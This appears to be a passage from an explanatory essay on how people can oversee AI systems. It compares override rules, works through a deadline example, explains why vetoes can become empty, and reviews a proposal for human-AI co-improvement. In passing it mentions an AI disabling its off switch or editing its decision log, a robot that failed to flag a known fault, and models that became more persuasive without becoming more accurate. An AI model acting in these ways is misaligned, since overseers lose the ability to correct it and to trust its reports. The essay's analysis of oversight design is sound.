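The table compares three rules for settling disagreements, whatever they are about.

| Rule | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The person may always override | She sees the action in time and can judge it | She rejects good proposals or approves bad ones |
| Whoever is likelier to be right decides | Reliable records of both parties' accuracy on similar cases | The records don't fit a new case, or the AI misjudges its own accuracy |
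| Someone removes certain options in advance | Knowledge of which options will do harm | Circumstances change and a removed option turns out to be the best one |

A permanent right to override protects people from an AI with the wrong model or the wrong goal, but it also lets the person's mistakes stand. In four of the seven clinical studies, doctors who overruled the AI were wrong more often than right.

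Giving the decision to whoever was more likely to be right would have worked better there. For the reason Carey gives, someone other than the AI needs to keep the records of who was right. This approach suits questions whose right answer people eventually learn, such as whether a lesion was cancerous. It doesn't suit questions such as how much risk a patient should accept, because no record can show who was "right" about that.

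Removing options can help people who change their minds in predictable ways. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) gives the example of a student who has three weeks to finish two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16. She counts this week's effort in full but everything later, including the reward, at half its value. She doesn't expect to weigh things this way next week.

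| | No deadline | First project due by the end of week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | She does no project and plans to do one in each later week | The same |
| Week 2 | One project now and one later seems to take 4 + 4/2 = 6 units, and leaving both seems to take 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so she leaves both | She can't leave both, and 6 is less than the 8 that the reward seems worth, so she does one |
| Week 3 | Both projects take 9 units, which is more than 8, so she drops out | The remaining project takes 4, so she finishes |

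Without the deadline, she spends 2 units of effort and gets nothing. With it, she spends 9 and gets 16.

Someone who plans consistently never gains from having fewer options. The deadline can also hurt the student if she falls ill in week 2, because she fails even if she would have done both projects in week 3. It is also hard to choose which options to remove, because Kleinberg and Oren found that people sometimes need options they will never use. Someone may start a task only because she expects to take an easier route later.

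Who removes the option also matters. Çelikok and colleagues don't let their AI remove any of the person's options, but the student could give one up herself by asking for a deadline. A designer can also remove options from the AI, for example by making it unable to disable its off switch. This leaves the person's options intact and protects her even if the AI's model is wrong.

These rules can work together. A hospital could let an AI decide the routine scans on which its independent record is better than the doctors', let any doctor reopen a case, and prevent the AI from changing the log of its decisions. The hospital would lose some accuracy when doctors wrongly overrode the AI, but it could still discover that the AI had become unreliable.

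### When the right to override is empty

A right to override does little to help people who find it too much trouble to use, like some of the simulated passengers near the doughnut shop. Someone who approves everything also has no real veto. In the off-switch example, she lets every bad action through, and the AI earns 2 points, the same as if it had never asked. An AI's help can weaken her veto further, since people who saw an assistant's suggestions caught fewer of its errors.

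AI agents in 2026 can work for hours without supervision, so a person who reads the record afterwards may find a mistake too late to stop it. If an agent takes 2,000 actions and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking one run takes almost 17 hours. If 1 per cent of the actions are mistakes, someone who checks 20 at random has only about an 18 per cent chance of finding any.

The AI could instead choose when to ask. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI learns when to act alone and when to ask, and the person chooses whether to trust it or step in. This saves the person time, but their veto then covers only the risks the AI raises. In Tong's warehouse, for example, the robot saw the broken bracket and still didn't ask.

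Asking about everything causes problems too. Tong shows that under the best arrangement the robot doesn't ask about actions it can identify as sound. Each question takes effort to answer, and a question meant as a warning may lead the operator to stop a good action. A designer could require approval for a few kinds of action that nobody can undo, such as deleting records or sending money, however the agent rates the risk. The person would then have few enough requests to consider each one properly.

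### Proposals for people and AI to improve together

A veto is also of little use if the person can no longer judge what the AI proposes. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), AI researchers at Meta, propose that AI should make people more capable as it improves. They want developers to build systems that do AI research with people, which they call co-improvement, instead of systems that improve themselves without people.

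They give two reasons. They expect faster progress, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer progress, because people can change its direction at every stage. They want new tests of how well an AI works with researchers to choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors. Developers could then train AI in these skills, as they already do in coding.

Weston and Foerster argue for this approach but don't test it. Their claim about speed is open to doubt, since experiments show that human-AI teams usually do worse than the better partner working alone, especially when the AI is the better one. They concede that AI will outpace people in more and more ways and expect successful co-improvement to produce a system that can improve itself. If that happens, people may slow the research down, and the case for keeping them involved will depend on safety and on their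 right to decide.

Competition would then make it harder to keep people involved, because a company that waited for its researchers to understand each step could fall behind one that didn't. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because he believed both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

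Other researchers want more autonomy for AI. Weston and Foerster discuss a proposal for AI systems that learn from their own experience and run their own experiments. Its supporters admit that this gives people fewer chances to intervene and so requires a lot of trust. Weston and Foerster also quote another writer who is content for people to play no big role in the distant future.

Weston and Foerster are also optimistic that more capable AI will be safer. They argue, for example, that users can trick models into breaking their rules because the models don't understand what is happening. This may be true of some failures, but language models trained on human ratings became better at convincing people without becoming more accurate. An AI research assistant with the same fault could persuade its colleagues to pursue a bad idea.

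Co-improvement therefore depends on whether people's own judgment improves. Researchers could measure this by regularly testing how well people find flaws in experiments when they have no AI help. People taught by the AI planning tutor were better at a simple task a day later, but it is much harder to teach people to judge research done by a system that knows more than they do.
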